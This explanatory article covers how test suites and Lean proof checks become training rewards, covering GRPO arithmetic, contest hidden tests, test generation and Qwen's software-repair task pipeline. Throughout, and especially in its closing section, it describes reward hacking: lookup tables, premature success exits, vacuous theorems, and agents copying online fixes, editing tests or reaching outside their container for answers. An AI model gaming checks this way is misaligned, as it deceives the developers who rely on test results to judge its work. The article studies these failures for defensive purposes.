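# Code execution tests and formal proof checkers as reward sources for training language models

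## How a test run or a proof check becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. During RLVR, the model attempts a task, a program checks the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that attempts like the ones that passed become more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these suitable subjects and tasks: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games that end in a win or a loss.

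The usual check for code is a test suite, which runs the submitted program on chosen inputs and compares each result with the expected one. For mathematics written in a formal language, the check can be a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant.

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because it determines the output. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, and the verifier is the program that checks rollouts.

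### One training step

At each step, the training software draws a batch of tasks. The policy writes several rollouts for each task, sampling tokens from its own probabilities so that rollouts on the same task differ. The verifier then checks each rollout. In the simplest arrangement, a pass receives a reward of 1 and a failure receives 0. The software compares the rewards, adjusts the policy's weights to make passing rollouts more likely, and gives the updated policy the next batch.

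The code that turns a test run into a number can be very short. The example in nilenso's *Reinforcement Learning with GRPO* writes the policy's program to one file and the tests to another, then runs them in a separate process. The reward is 1.0 if the process exits normally and 0.0 if it ends in an error or takes longer than eight seconds. Rewards from Lean have the same form. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) gave their policy a theorem to prove and set the reward to 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it did not.

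A large training run needs too many verdicts for a person to supply. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1-Zero was trained on 32 questions per step, with 16 attempts at each, for 10,400 steps, or more than five million marked attempts in total. A rule marked the mathematics answers by comparing each final answer with a reference, and a compiler and a suite of predefined test cases marked the contest programs. Over the run, the model's accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

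### GRPO on eight rollouts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turned those verdicts into weight updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older method, PPO, that needs less compute. PPO trains a second network, about the size of the policy, to estimate the policy's expected reward. GRPO drops this network and uses the average reward of the group, meaning all rollouts on the same task, as the estimate. The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* still came from a learned model, but a year later DeepSeek-R1 applied GRPO to verdicts from programs.

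For each rollout GRPO computes a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a programming task and three pass. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, so the mean is 3/8, or 0.375. With pass/fail rewards the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of rollouts and k the number that passed; here it is √15/8, or 0.484. Each passing rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each failing one (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do. The same formula gives these values for other groups of eight:

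| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no update | none |

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. If a program passes after long, partly mistaken reasoning, the update reinforces the mistakes along with the rest, and the useful parts are reinforced more than the mistakes only over many rollouts.

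Two restraints keep a single batch from distorting the policy. For each token, the software divides the new probability by the one the policy assigned when it generated the rollout, and it stops rewarding further change once this ratio leaves a set band. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, gives the typical band as about 20% either side of 1. Many runs also penalize the policy for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

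A lone pass has a large advantage, but it does not follow that its group moves the policy most. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass/fail rewards the whole group's update equals

standard deviation × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the failures)

where a rollout's "direction" is the change of weights that would make it more likely. The multiplier is greatest when half the group passes and falls to zero as the group approaches agreement. The proof concerns the first update on fresh rollouts and leaves out the two restraints.

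### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

When all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

A group of G rollouts produces no update when all of them pass or all fail. If the policy has probability p of solving the task in one attempt, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.5 and G = 8, that is under 1%. At p = 0.05, it is about 66% with 8 rollouts and 44% with 16. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates from 64 attempts each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update on average. The model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, and for those the formula predicts no update at any group size.

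Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for any of the model's attempts to pass. This kind of reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reinforce. But a model can still learn when many steps have no reward. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed no reward, and then found that it was learning steadily from the others.

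Tasks also have to get harder as the policy improves, because tasks that only some rollouts in a group once solved become tasks that all of them solve. Developers deal with this by selecting tasks and by discarding groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. He and colleagues began with about 140,000 theorem statements and kept about 10,000 that an earlier search, which used a great deal of compute, had proved. During training, they stored rollouts with a non-zero advantage and updated the policy only when they had a full batch. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also discards groups with identical rewards and samples replacements, which requires extra rollouts.

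A group whose rollouts all pass or all fail produces no update because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and a different formula can avoid this. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, a 2026 paper on small groups, reports a run with groups of four and a GRPO variant that omits the division, in which 69% of the logged groups produced no update. The paper proposes giving each pass +1 and each failure −1 regardless of the other rollouts, so that a group of failures still pushes the policy away from those outputs. With groups of four, this scored 45.4 percentage points higher. With groups of eight, the gap was about four points (85.8% against 81.7%), which suggests that the small group size caused much of the problem.

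There is some dispute over how much new ability the training loop creates, even when groups contain both successes and failures. He and colleagues found that GRPO training helped their model prove more theorems when it had between one and 16 attempts at each, but with hundreds of attempts, the model did better before the training. They traced this to GRPO almost never raising the probability of correct proofs that the model was unlikely to produce. Adding a bonus for such proofs improved the results at large numbers of attempts. In their setting, plain GRPO had mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do with more tries.

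### One function and one theorem

Take a task that asks for a Python function returning twice a number. A possible answer and a suite of three tests look like this:

```python
def double(n):
    return n + n

assert double(0) == 0
assert double(2) == 4
assert double(3) == 6
```

The verifier runs the three tests and returns a pass if none of them raises an error. A pass means that the function gave the expected result on 0, 2 and 3. Most programs that get these three cases right also get 4 and −1 right, but a pass doesn't guarantee it.

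The corresponding fact about numbers is a theorem, and in Lean it takes one line:

```lean
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega
```

Everything between the name and `:=` is the formal statement, a theorem written in the proof assistant's language. Here the theorem is that for every natural number n, n + n equals 2 × n. The proof is `by omega`. `omega` is a tactic, a command that closes the current goal or turns it into simpler ones. The Lean textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* describes tactics as instructions for constructing a proof. `omega` handles linear arithmetic, meaning statements built from addition, subtraction, comparison and constants, with no variable multiplied by another. The tutorial *Proofs* uses it for the same equation. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof that the tactic has built. The tutorial's attempt to prove that 1 + 1 = 3 ends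 in an error message, and a policy that submitted it would earn no reward.

When Lean accepts the proof, the theorem holds for every natural number, including those no test would reach. However, the proof establishes only what the theorem states. The theorem above does not cover negative numbers or fractions, and it does not refer to the Python function. To prove that function correct, someone would first have to describe both the function and its intended behavior in a formal language.

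Tests offer an obvious way to give partial credit, which a yes-or-no proof check does not. Suppose the policy writes `return n * n`. Squaring gives 0 for 0 and 4 for 2, so the function passes two tests and fails only on 3. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the function gets 0.67 instead of 0. Failed attempts in a group can then get different scores. Verma recommends graded rewards for this reason, but warns that they give a policy more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right.

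The warning about partial credit is more serious under GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards. Suppose three of eight rollouts square the number and earn 0.67 each, while the other five pass no test and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.323, so the squaring programs get an advantage of +1.29 and the rest get −0.77. Three correct programs and five failures would get the same advantages, so in this group partial credit pushes the policy towards squaring as hard as full credit would push it towards doubling. If a later group contains a correct program, that program will have the higher advantage and the push can reverse, but until then training reinforces the wrong function.

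### Wrong verdicts and reward hacking

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The squaring function would be a false positive if only the first two of the three tests were run. A function that looks up stored answers for 0, 2 and 3 passes all three tests but fails on every other number. In the group of eight with three passes, such a function gets the same +1.29 as a genuine solution. If it is the only pass in its group, it gets +2.65, and the whole update moves the model towards a wrong program.

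A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Suppose the task asks only for twice the number, but the suite also compares the printed result with the text "4". A function that returns 4.0 is correct but fails. A correct program also fails if it exceeds nilenso's eight-second limit on a busy machine. In the worked group, such a program would have an advantage of −0.77, and training would make it less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes wrong solutions that pass the check as the only failure mode of verifiable rewards, which leaves out false negatives.

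Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. A lookup table that returns the expected outputs is a simple example, if the policy can see or guess the tests. A program that passes because nobody tested the input that triggers its bug is also a false positive, but this is not normally called hacking. Training can blur the distinction, because the update makes a shortcut that passed by luck more frequent, and the policy may come to use it regularly. Developers therefore often base the reward on hidden tests, which the policy never sees.

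Reward hacking is also a main reason for preferring programs to learned reward models, which are neural networks trained, usually on human preferences, to predict how good an answer is. DeepSeek-AI didn't use such models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in large training runs and resource-intensive to retrain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a program's result is less noisy, but passes may be rare and the check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

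### Two questions to ask of a check

Whether a check applies its criterion correctly is a separate question from whether that criterion is what people wanted. The official Lean reference manual similarly distinguishes "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean".

With tests, the criterion is that the program gives the listed results on the listed inputs, but the check can misapply it. For example, nilenso's reward function checks only the exit status of the test process, so a submission that ended the process with a success code before any test had run would receive a reward of 1.0. A better harness would fix that but still accept the lookup table, because the table does give the three listed results. That fault is in the choice of tests, and fixing it requires more or different ones.

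In Lean, misapplying the criterion would mean accepting a proof that does not establish the formal statement. This is much harder to bring about than a premature exit, although the manual does advise extra precautions for unreviewed proofs written by AI. A badly chosen criterion takes no more than a slip of the pen. Suppose someone wants to state that doubling a positive number makes it larger, and types the condition the wrong way round:

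```lean
theorem grows (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n < n + n := by omega
```

No natural number is below zero, so the theorem is true only because it applies to no cases. Lean correctly accepts the proof, and a policy that submitted it would earn the full reward without proving anything about doubling.

He et al. call Lean a perfect verifier, which is fair for most purposes if it means that Lean applies its own criterion correctly. However, their theorem statements came from autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, and Lean does not check whether a translation kept the meaning of the original problem. Their selection of provable statements would not necessarily catch these errors either, because a statement with an impossible condition is among the easiest to prove.

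## Contest programming: training a model against hidden tests

Programming contests already have most of what a training reward needs. Each problem specifies the exact input and output format, shows one or more example tests, and limits the time and memory a program may use. The organizers hold back further tests and accept only programs that pass those too. *RefineRL* (2026), a training method for contest problems, similarly defines a problem as a statement, a set of public tests and a set of private tests. The private tests serve as the hidden tests in training.

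Contest solutions are also short programs, usually a single file that reads and prints text, so a verifier can run them in seconds without installing the rest of a software project. There are many problems to train on. CodeContests, a dataset Google DeepMind released in 2022, has 13,328 training problems. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, collected 22,000 from 16 families of contests and from online programming sites.

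### Rewards from running code, 2022 to 2024

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) based a program's reward on its outcome: −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1.0 if it passed every test. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the outcome, and its internal estimates provided a score for each token. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the best models solved more than 2% of problems with one attempt and more than 20% with a thousand.

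Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) write in *CODERL+* that the early work, with gains of this size, did not make reinforcement learning a compelling alternative to supervised training on example solutions, and that interest returned only with DeepSeek-R1. RLEF (reinforcement learning from execution feedback) came out in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek-R1, and appeared at ICML in 2025. It used test results both as a reward and as text for the model to read.

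### The RLEF loop

In *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), one rollout contains up to three programs. The policy reads the problem and writes a Python program, which the software runs on the public tests. If any test fails, the policy receives a message that lists each failed input with the expected and actual outputs, an error trace, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory. The policy then writes another program with all the earlier attempts and messages in view. The rollout ends when a program passes the public tests or the policy has used its three attempts. The software runs the hidden tests only at that point, on the last program.

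The reward is +1 if that program passes every test, public and hidden, and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code lowers the reward by a further 0.2, because in early runs the model had drifted into writing invalid code in the turns before the last. There is also the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. PPO, GRPO's predecessor, uses the combined reward to update the weights.

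One reason to keep the hidden tests separate is that the failure messages quote the expected outputs, so a policy rewarded on the public tests could copy those outputs into its next program. Most problems also have very few public tests, with a median of one and a range of one to seven in the dataset's validation and test sets.

One published example shows how the messages can help. The task is to find the largest remainder from dividing one number between l and r by another in that range that is no larger. The trained model's first program printed 13 where the answer was 12. Its second tried every divisor from l to r. This was correct but would have taken about two minutes on a range of nearly a billion, and the message reported a timeout. The third computed the best divisor directly and was correct and fast.

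### What the model learned from feedback

Gehring and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on CodeContests, leaving out 669 problems that lacked public or private tests. They evaluated the models on 165 other problems. The table shows the percentage solved when each model could write three programs per problem, either independently or in sequence with feedback.

| Model | Independent | With feedback |
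|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, the feedback was nearly useless. The untrained models often returned the same program even though the feedback pointed out its errors, and GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time, also did slightly worse with feedback than without. After training, the 70B model solved 40.1% of the problems with at most three programs per problem. The previous best result was 29%, from a hand-built system called AlphaCodium that used GPT-4 and chose five submissions from 100 programs per problem.

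Ablations, which remove one part of a method, help explain the gain. When the 8B model trained without seeing any test results, it solved 10.9% of the test problems, only slightly more than the 10.5% it solved before training. That run also dropped the rule that stops a rollout once the public tests pass, so the model could replace a good first program with a bad third one. Supervised training on 313,639 successful rollouts did not improve either model's score on the test set.

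Another experiment gave the trained models failure messages from an unrelated problem. Their success rate on a single rollout fell, and the drop was larger when they had more turns. But the chance that at least one of ten rollouts succeeded fell only slightly. So the models had learned to use the messages and also to try something different after a failure, which helps even when the message is irrelevant.

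Training helped less as the number of attempts grew. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, it raised the 70B model only from 50.3% to 54.5%. This matches what He and colleagues found with Lean proofs.

### What contest systems reach in 2026

Contest results have since risen far above these. Ficek and colleagues ran a model called Ultra-CC on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 points out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. The best human score was 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise it.

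Hidden-test rewards account for less of this than one might expect. Ultra-CC was trained on 477,642 worked solutions from another model and had no reinforcement learning on code in this project. It did start from what Ficek and colleagues call an "RLVR-teacher" checkpoint, so verifiable rewards had probably shaped it earlier. For a smaller model, Nano-CC, supervised training raised the score on the 2025 IOI from 21.7% to 46.7%, and GRPO with a pass/fail reward then raised it to 48.5%. Ficek and colleagues suggest that GRPO added little because the supervised model was already strong, the rollouts in many groups all passed or all failed, and a single verdict gives little guidance about a rollout of up to 255,000 tokens.

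Test results helped Nano-CC much more while it was answering problems. The IOI divides each problem into subtasks with separate scores, and the system fed those scores back to the model over five rounds of ten submissions, which raised its total from 291 points to 468. *Solvita* (2026) similarly credits the loop around the model for ratings above 3,000 on the contest site Codeforces, where the same models alone reached 2,700 to 2,850. Both systems rely on the ability to revise a program after seeing its results, which RLEF trained for.

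### Where contest tests go wrong

The first weakness is poor test coverage. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, estimated a false positive rate of 62% before repairs. Its developers created extra tests by altering existing inputs, and dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests or whose tests all had the same output. The estimated rate fell to 4%. Many training problems are still poorly covered. In TACO, another large collection, about 4,000 problems have five tests or fewer.

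Slow programs can also pass if the tests use only small inputs. The second program in the RLEF example is correct on every range, and on a range like 8 to 26 it finishes at once. Without a test near the upper limit, it would have earned the full reward. The AlphaCode paper calls such cases "slow positives". They matter because contest problems often have an obvious slow solution, and the task is to find a fast one.

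Other problems have several valid answers. If a problem asks for any two positive numbers that add up to 10, and the stored output is "3 7", a program that prints "4 6" is right, but a verifier that compares text rejects it. Contest organizers therefore write a small checking program for each such problem. RefineRL's definition of a contest likewise separates running the code from judging its output. A training set that includes the stored outputs but not the checkers will produce false negatives. Ficek and colleagues kept only problems whose verdicts were consistent across reference and generated solutions, which should remove some of these false negatives.

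### Generating better tests

A language model can write more tests, but if asked for them directly, it tends to produce few, and some break the problem's rules about the input. In *Themis* (AAAI 2026), Ye, Liu and colleagues had models write programs that produce tests. A generator produces ordinary inputs, edge cases and complex inputs, and a validator checks that each input obeys the limits in the problem statement. The software discards invalid inputs and runs a known correct solution on the rest to get the expected outputs. Between about a quarter and a half of the tests failed the checks, depending on which model wrote the programs.

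Themis also shrinks the test suites, because running every test on every rollout would take a lot of compute. It uses models of different sizes to write faulty solutions, as programmers of different skill might, and keeps the tests that expose their errors. It also keeps the longest inputs, which catch slow programs, and the shortest, which often catch mistakes at the boundaries. This reduces the suites to about 20 tests, a fifth of their original size.

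When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the validators and generators, the full suites caught 95.6% of a set of wrong programs, the reduced suites caught 94.7%, and the dataset's original tests caught 89.3%. The process failed to produce a suite for about 8% of problems. Models also wrote the wrong programs, using the same method that guided the reduction, so the reduced suites may catch a smaller share of the mistakes a policy makes during training. Problems with several valid answers still need a checker, because every expected output comes from one reference solution.

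The new tests improved training modestly. Ye and colleagues trained four Qwen models of 7 billion parameters on TACO with either the original tests or the new ones. The new tests raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. The improvement was larger where the original tests were worse. On KodCode, a synthetic dataset, wrong programs passed so often that nearly every rollout soon earned the full reward, leaving almost no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. After they filtered out problems that were too easy or had too few tests, training produced a LiveCodeBench score of 17.5%, and replacing the remaining tests with Themis's raised it to 19.4%.

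Themis needs a correct solution to each problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that needs only some existing tests. One model writes 16 programs and 16 new tests for each problem, and the software runs every program on every test. A program counts as correct if it passes the existing tests. A new test that accepts all the correct programs earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. A new test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.

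If six of 16 programs are correct, CURE gives a reward of 7 to a test that accepts all six and rejects seven of the ten wrong ones. A test that all 16 pass gets 0, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial tests. Wrong programs passed 36.5% of the valid tests with CURE's reward, compared with 42.2% with a simpler reward that gave 1 whenever all the correct programs passed.

After training on 4,500 CodeContests problems, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote valid tests for held-out problems 86.0% of the time, up from 43.8%. Its programs improved less, from 25.6% to 32.1% correct. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way supplied all the tests for training another model, which improved about as much as it did when trained with the existing tests. This suggests a way to train on problems that have no tests, but the model that wrote the tests had learned from existing ones. If those existing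 tests cover too few cases, CURE counts some wrong programs as correct and penalizes new tests that expose them.

### Partial credit and the nearly right program

CURE pays its programs according to the number of existing tests they pass. Such partial credit can reinforce a wrong program, as it did with the squaring function, and it can even rank a crude program above a nearly right one. Take a common exercise: given a list of numbers, print the largest total of any unbroken run within it. This program is nearly right:

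```python
best = current = 0
for x in numbers:
    current = max(x, current + x)
    best = max(best, current)
print(best)
```

The program correctly prints 4 for the list 2, −1, 3. It fails only when every number is negative, because `best` starts at 0 and never falls. Starting `best` at the first number in the list fixes this. A much cruder program prints the largest single number. That is correct when every number is negative, because adding another number makes the total smaller, but it prints 3 for 2, −1, 3, where the answer is 4.

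Suppose the suite has six tests with all-negative lists and four with mixed lists on which the crude program fails. The crude program passes six tests and earns 0.6, while the nearly right one passes four and earns 0.4. In a group of eight rollouts with six crude programs and two nearly right ones, GRPO gives each crude program an advantage of +0.58 and each nearly right one −1.73. Partial credit therefore makes the policy less likely to write the better algorithm, whereas a pass/fail reward would have produced no update from this group.

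VeRPO, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, proposed in January 2026, makes the value of each test depend on how many programs in the group pass it. The starting weight is

weight = exp(−2 × pass rate)

In the example, six of the eight programs pass each all-negative test, so each of these tests has a pass rate of 0.75 and a weight of 0.22. Each mixed test has a pass rate of 0.25 and a weight of 0.61. VeRPO then divides each weight by a measure of how many tests have a similar pass rate. This measure is nearly 6 for the all-negative tests and nearly 4 for the mixed ones, so each group contributes about as much as a single test, however many tests it contains. The crude program's reward becomes 6 × 0.22/6 = 0.22 and the nearly right program's becomes 4 × 0.61/4 = 0.61, so the update now favours the nearly right program.

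The division matters when there are many easy tests. With 20 all-negative tests instead of six, the crude program would score 4.5 and the nearly right one 2.4 on the starting weights alone. Dividing returns the scores to 0.22 and 0.61. VeRPO also adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite, so that partial success does not become the goal.

However, the weights depend on how rarely programs in the group pass a test, not on how close a program is to being correct. If six of the eight programs had been nearly right and two crude, the all-negative tests would have been the ones rarely passed, and each crude program would have earned 0.61, compared with 0.22 for each nearly right one. VeRPO would then have pushed the model toward the crude programs, as plain partial credit does. The reward for a complete pass would not have helped, because no program in the group passed every test.

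Qwen3-8B, which could revise each program up to three times, solved 40.4% of a set of Codeforces problems when trained with VeRPO and 31.6% when trained with GRPO and a pass/fail reward. VeRPO's other changes to the training formula reached 34.7% without the weighted tests, so the tests account for only part of the difference. The average gain across six benchmarks was about three points. With pass/fail rewards, 60% to 70% of the groups produced no update, compared with under 25% for VeRPO.

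Wang and colleagues also tried the plain fraction of tests passed as a reward. They describe such simple schemes as potentially counterproductive, but their results were mixed. Used alone, the plain fraction did worse than pass/fail on LiveCodeBench (29.6% against 30.5%) but better on the Codeforces problems (33.4% against 31.6%). Combined with VeRPO's reward for a complete pass, it did better than pass/fail GRPO on all five benchmarks in that comparison, but worse than the weighted version on each.

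## Repairing real software: the Qwen team's test-based rewards

A contest problem involves writing one short program from scratch. Professional programmers mostly change existing software, and the requests they receive are seldom as exact as a contest problem. Training a model for this work requires a working copy of real software, a request to change it, and a way to check whether the change succeeded.

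The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba has published detailed accounts of how it builds such tasks and what went wrong when it trained on them. Its policies work as agents, issuing commands, reading the output and editing files until they submit a change. In one set of runs, a rollout could last 200 turns. The reward still comes from running tests at the end.

### From a merged pull request to a task

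Programmers keep a project's files and their change history in a repository. Many repositories are public on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug describes it in an "issue". A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes tests for the new behaviour, and the maintainers merge it if they approve. A merged pull request can therefore supply a written request, tests, and an accepted fix, known as the gold patch.

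Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A developer corrects the date calculation and adds a test that enters that date. To turn this fix into a task, the pipeline has to restore the bug, keep the new test, and get the old program running on a new machine.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team does this automatically. A language model first separates each pull request's test changes from its fix, and the pipeline discards pull requests without tests. A second agent, the builder, then receives the old code with the new tests added, installs the libraries the program needs, and writes a short script to run the tests. The script's exit status shows whether the tests passed, so the same method works for any programming language. The pipeline saves the finished setup as a Docker image, a snapshot from which it can start any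 number of identical containers.

The builder can switch the repository between its broken and repaired states. Its script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. If the script gives any other result, the builder is notified of the failure and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, retrying raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

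Running the tests before and after the fix exposes several faults. A script that always passes will pass on the broken code, and tests run in a container that lacks a necessary library will fail on the repaired code. But a script can fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code without running the program, by searching the source files for a line that appears only in the fix. Such a script would reject a correct repair written in different words and accept a faulty one that contained the line. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model inspect each script during the build and reject those that only searched the text.

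Builders took this shortcut fairly often. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4 produced scripts that distinguished the two states in 85.6% of cases, but only 75.6% also passed the inspection. The Qwen team's own builder, trained on successful builds that didn't use the shortcut, scored 82.5% and 78.4% on the same two measures. Its success rate was lowest on C and C++ projects, at 57.5%.

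The pipeline started with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. Filters for size, tests and a linked issue left about a million, and the builder succeeded on 75.9% of those. Another 90,571 tasks used the pull request's own description in place of an issue, bringing the total to 807,693 tasks from nearly 53,000 repositories.

The team also makes tasks by adding bugs to working software. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the pipeline uses repositories that already have a container and tests, and keeps a bug only if it makes an existing test fail and undoing it makes the test pass again. A model then writes the issue that a user might have filed. This produced about 800,000 more tasks, without a new container for each one.

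Plain pass/fail rewards from these tasks can improve a model. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model, after removing tasks that were too easy or too hard for it. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real issues in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42%. That score counts every passing repair, including any obtained by a shortcut.

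### What the before-and-after check leaves open

The before-and-after check shows that the developer's fix changes the test results, but it can't show that the tests match the written issue, because it never uses the issue. The fix and the tests come from the same pull request and usually the same person, so they tend to agree even when both depart from the issue.

One issue in the Qwen team's collection, from a project that translates code for graphics processors, consists of the words "do-while loop". The pull request added that kind of loop and support for certain bitwise operations, and the tests check both. The tests fail on the old code and pass on the new code, as the pipeline requires. But a policy that correctly adds only the do-while loop fails them, a false negative it could not avoid by reading the issue more carefully.

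In another task, the policy has to write code that deletes a dataset. The developer misspelled a word in the message the program prints, and the test checks for the misspelled message, so a policy that spells the word correctly gets no reward.

A third task has the opposite fault as well. A user of PlasmaPy, a physics library, reported that it would not load when an optional component was missing. The tests cover physics calculations unrelated to loading, so a policy can fail them after fixing the reported problem or pass them without fixing it.

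Some issues don't contain the information needed to fix the bug. One refers the reader to comments in a private chat channel and never describes the bug that the tests check, an overflow with very large numbers.

Contest problems have some of these faults too, but contest writers prepare the statement and tests for strangers who will be judged on them. People who file issues are usually writing to colleagues who know the project, and developers write tests to protect the project against later mistakes, not to grade other solutions. Public collections of repair tasks contain many of these faults.

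### Using a model to judge the tasks

The Qwen team built a quality judge to find these faults without having people read hundreds of thousands of tasks. The judge is an agent that works inside the task's container, where it can inspect the code, read the request and the test script, run commands, and consult the gold patch. Its instructions describe the gold patch as helpful but possibly imperfect.

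It rates each task on two criteria. The first is whether the request is clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt, on a scale from 0 (well defined) to 3 (nearly impossible to understand). The second is whether the tests match the request or are stricter or more lenient than it. Strict tests cause false negatives because they check for details the request doesn't specify, and lenient tests cause false positives because they don't check part of the problem.

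The team compared the judge with human labels on a set of tasks, and the version that Chen and colleagues described agreed with those labels 78.72% of the time. A judge with that accuracy can still improve a collection considerably. If 300 of 1,000 tasks are bad and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it would keep about 551 good tasks and 64 bad ones, lowering the share of bad tasks from 30% to about 10%. It would also discard 149 good tasks, but that loss matters less to the team, which has millions of pull requests to draw on, than it would to a group with a few thousand tasks.

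Real errors are unlikely to divide so evenly, so overall accuracy is not enough to choose a filter. Precision and recall are more useful for judging how well a filter catches bad tasks. Precision is the share of rejected tasks that really are bad, so a judge with low precision throws away good tasks. Recall is the share of all bad tasks that the judge rejects, so low recall leaves bad tasks in training. A judge that accepted every task in the example would have an accuracy of 70% but a recall of zero.

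The team then trained with and without the filter. Filtering improved the policy's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks, but not on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of Python issues. This supports filtering, but the benefit evidently depends on what the benchmark measures.

The team also examined tasks that the policy never solved, and found that many were badly posed rather than hard. Unsolved tasks produce no GRPO update, so the badly posed ones mostly waste computing time, and each attempt needs its own container. But developers commonly measure difficulty by failure rate and save the tasks with the highest rates for a stronger model. A collection of "hard" tasks chosen that way will contain many that no model can solve from the information given.

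A filter based on success rates, such as the one Chen and colleagues applied before training, removes many of the impossible tasks without anyone reading them. It is much less useful against lenient tests, because a task whose tests accept some wrong repairs has a moderate success rate and so looks like ideal training material. Finding such tasks requires comparing the tests with the request, as the quality judge does.

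### Shortcuts to a passing test

Even when a task is well posed and its tests are sound, an agent may pass without working out the repair itself. The tasks come from public projects, so a correct fix is usually online, and an agent with a command line and a network connection may find it.

The Qwen team sorted the shortcuts in its rollouts into seven kinds. Three involve finding the answer: copying an existing fix, searching outside sources for information about that fix, and looking through the project's stored history. Two involve interfering with the check, by changing either the tests and their expected results or the settings they run under. In the last two, the agent tailors its code to tests it can see or bases its decisions on guesses about how the grading works.

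The team had closed several known leaks before it counted these behaviours. Agents retrieved an existing fix in only 4.32% of rollouts, but 72.34% of those rollouts passed, compared with roughly 60% overall. Searching for outside information about the fix was mildly associated with passing. Rollouts with any of the other five behaviours passed less often than average.

These figures show which behaviours correlated with success, but the behaviours may not have caused it. An agent may search a project's history because it is stuck, in which case the low pass rate partly reflects a hard task. The labels are also broad. In one of the team's examples of interference with tests, the agent was told not to change any tests and created a separate file to reproduce the bug. Programmers routinely create such files, but the team classed this as risky because a file left among the tests could affect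 the verdict.

For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the team removed the parts of the stored history that could reveal later fixes, but as reinforcement learning went on, agents increasingly tried to recover that information from outside the container. GRPO reinforces every token of a passing rollout, including the commands that located the answer, even though the team had set no separate reward for searching.

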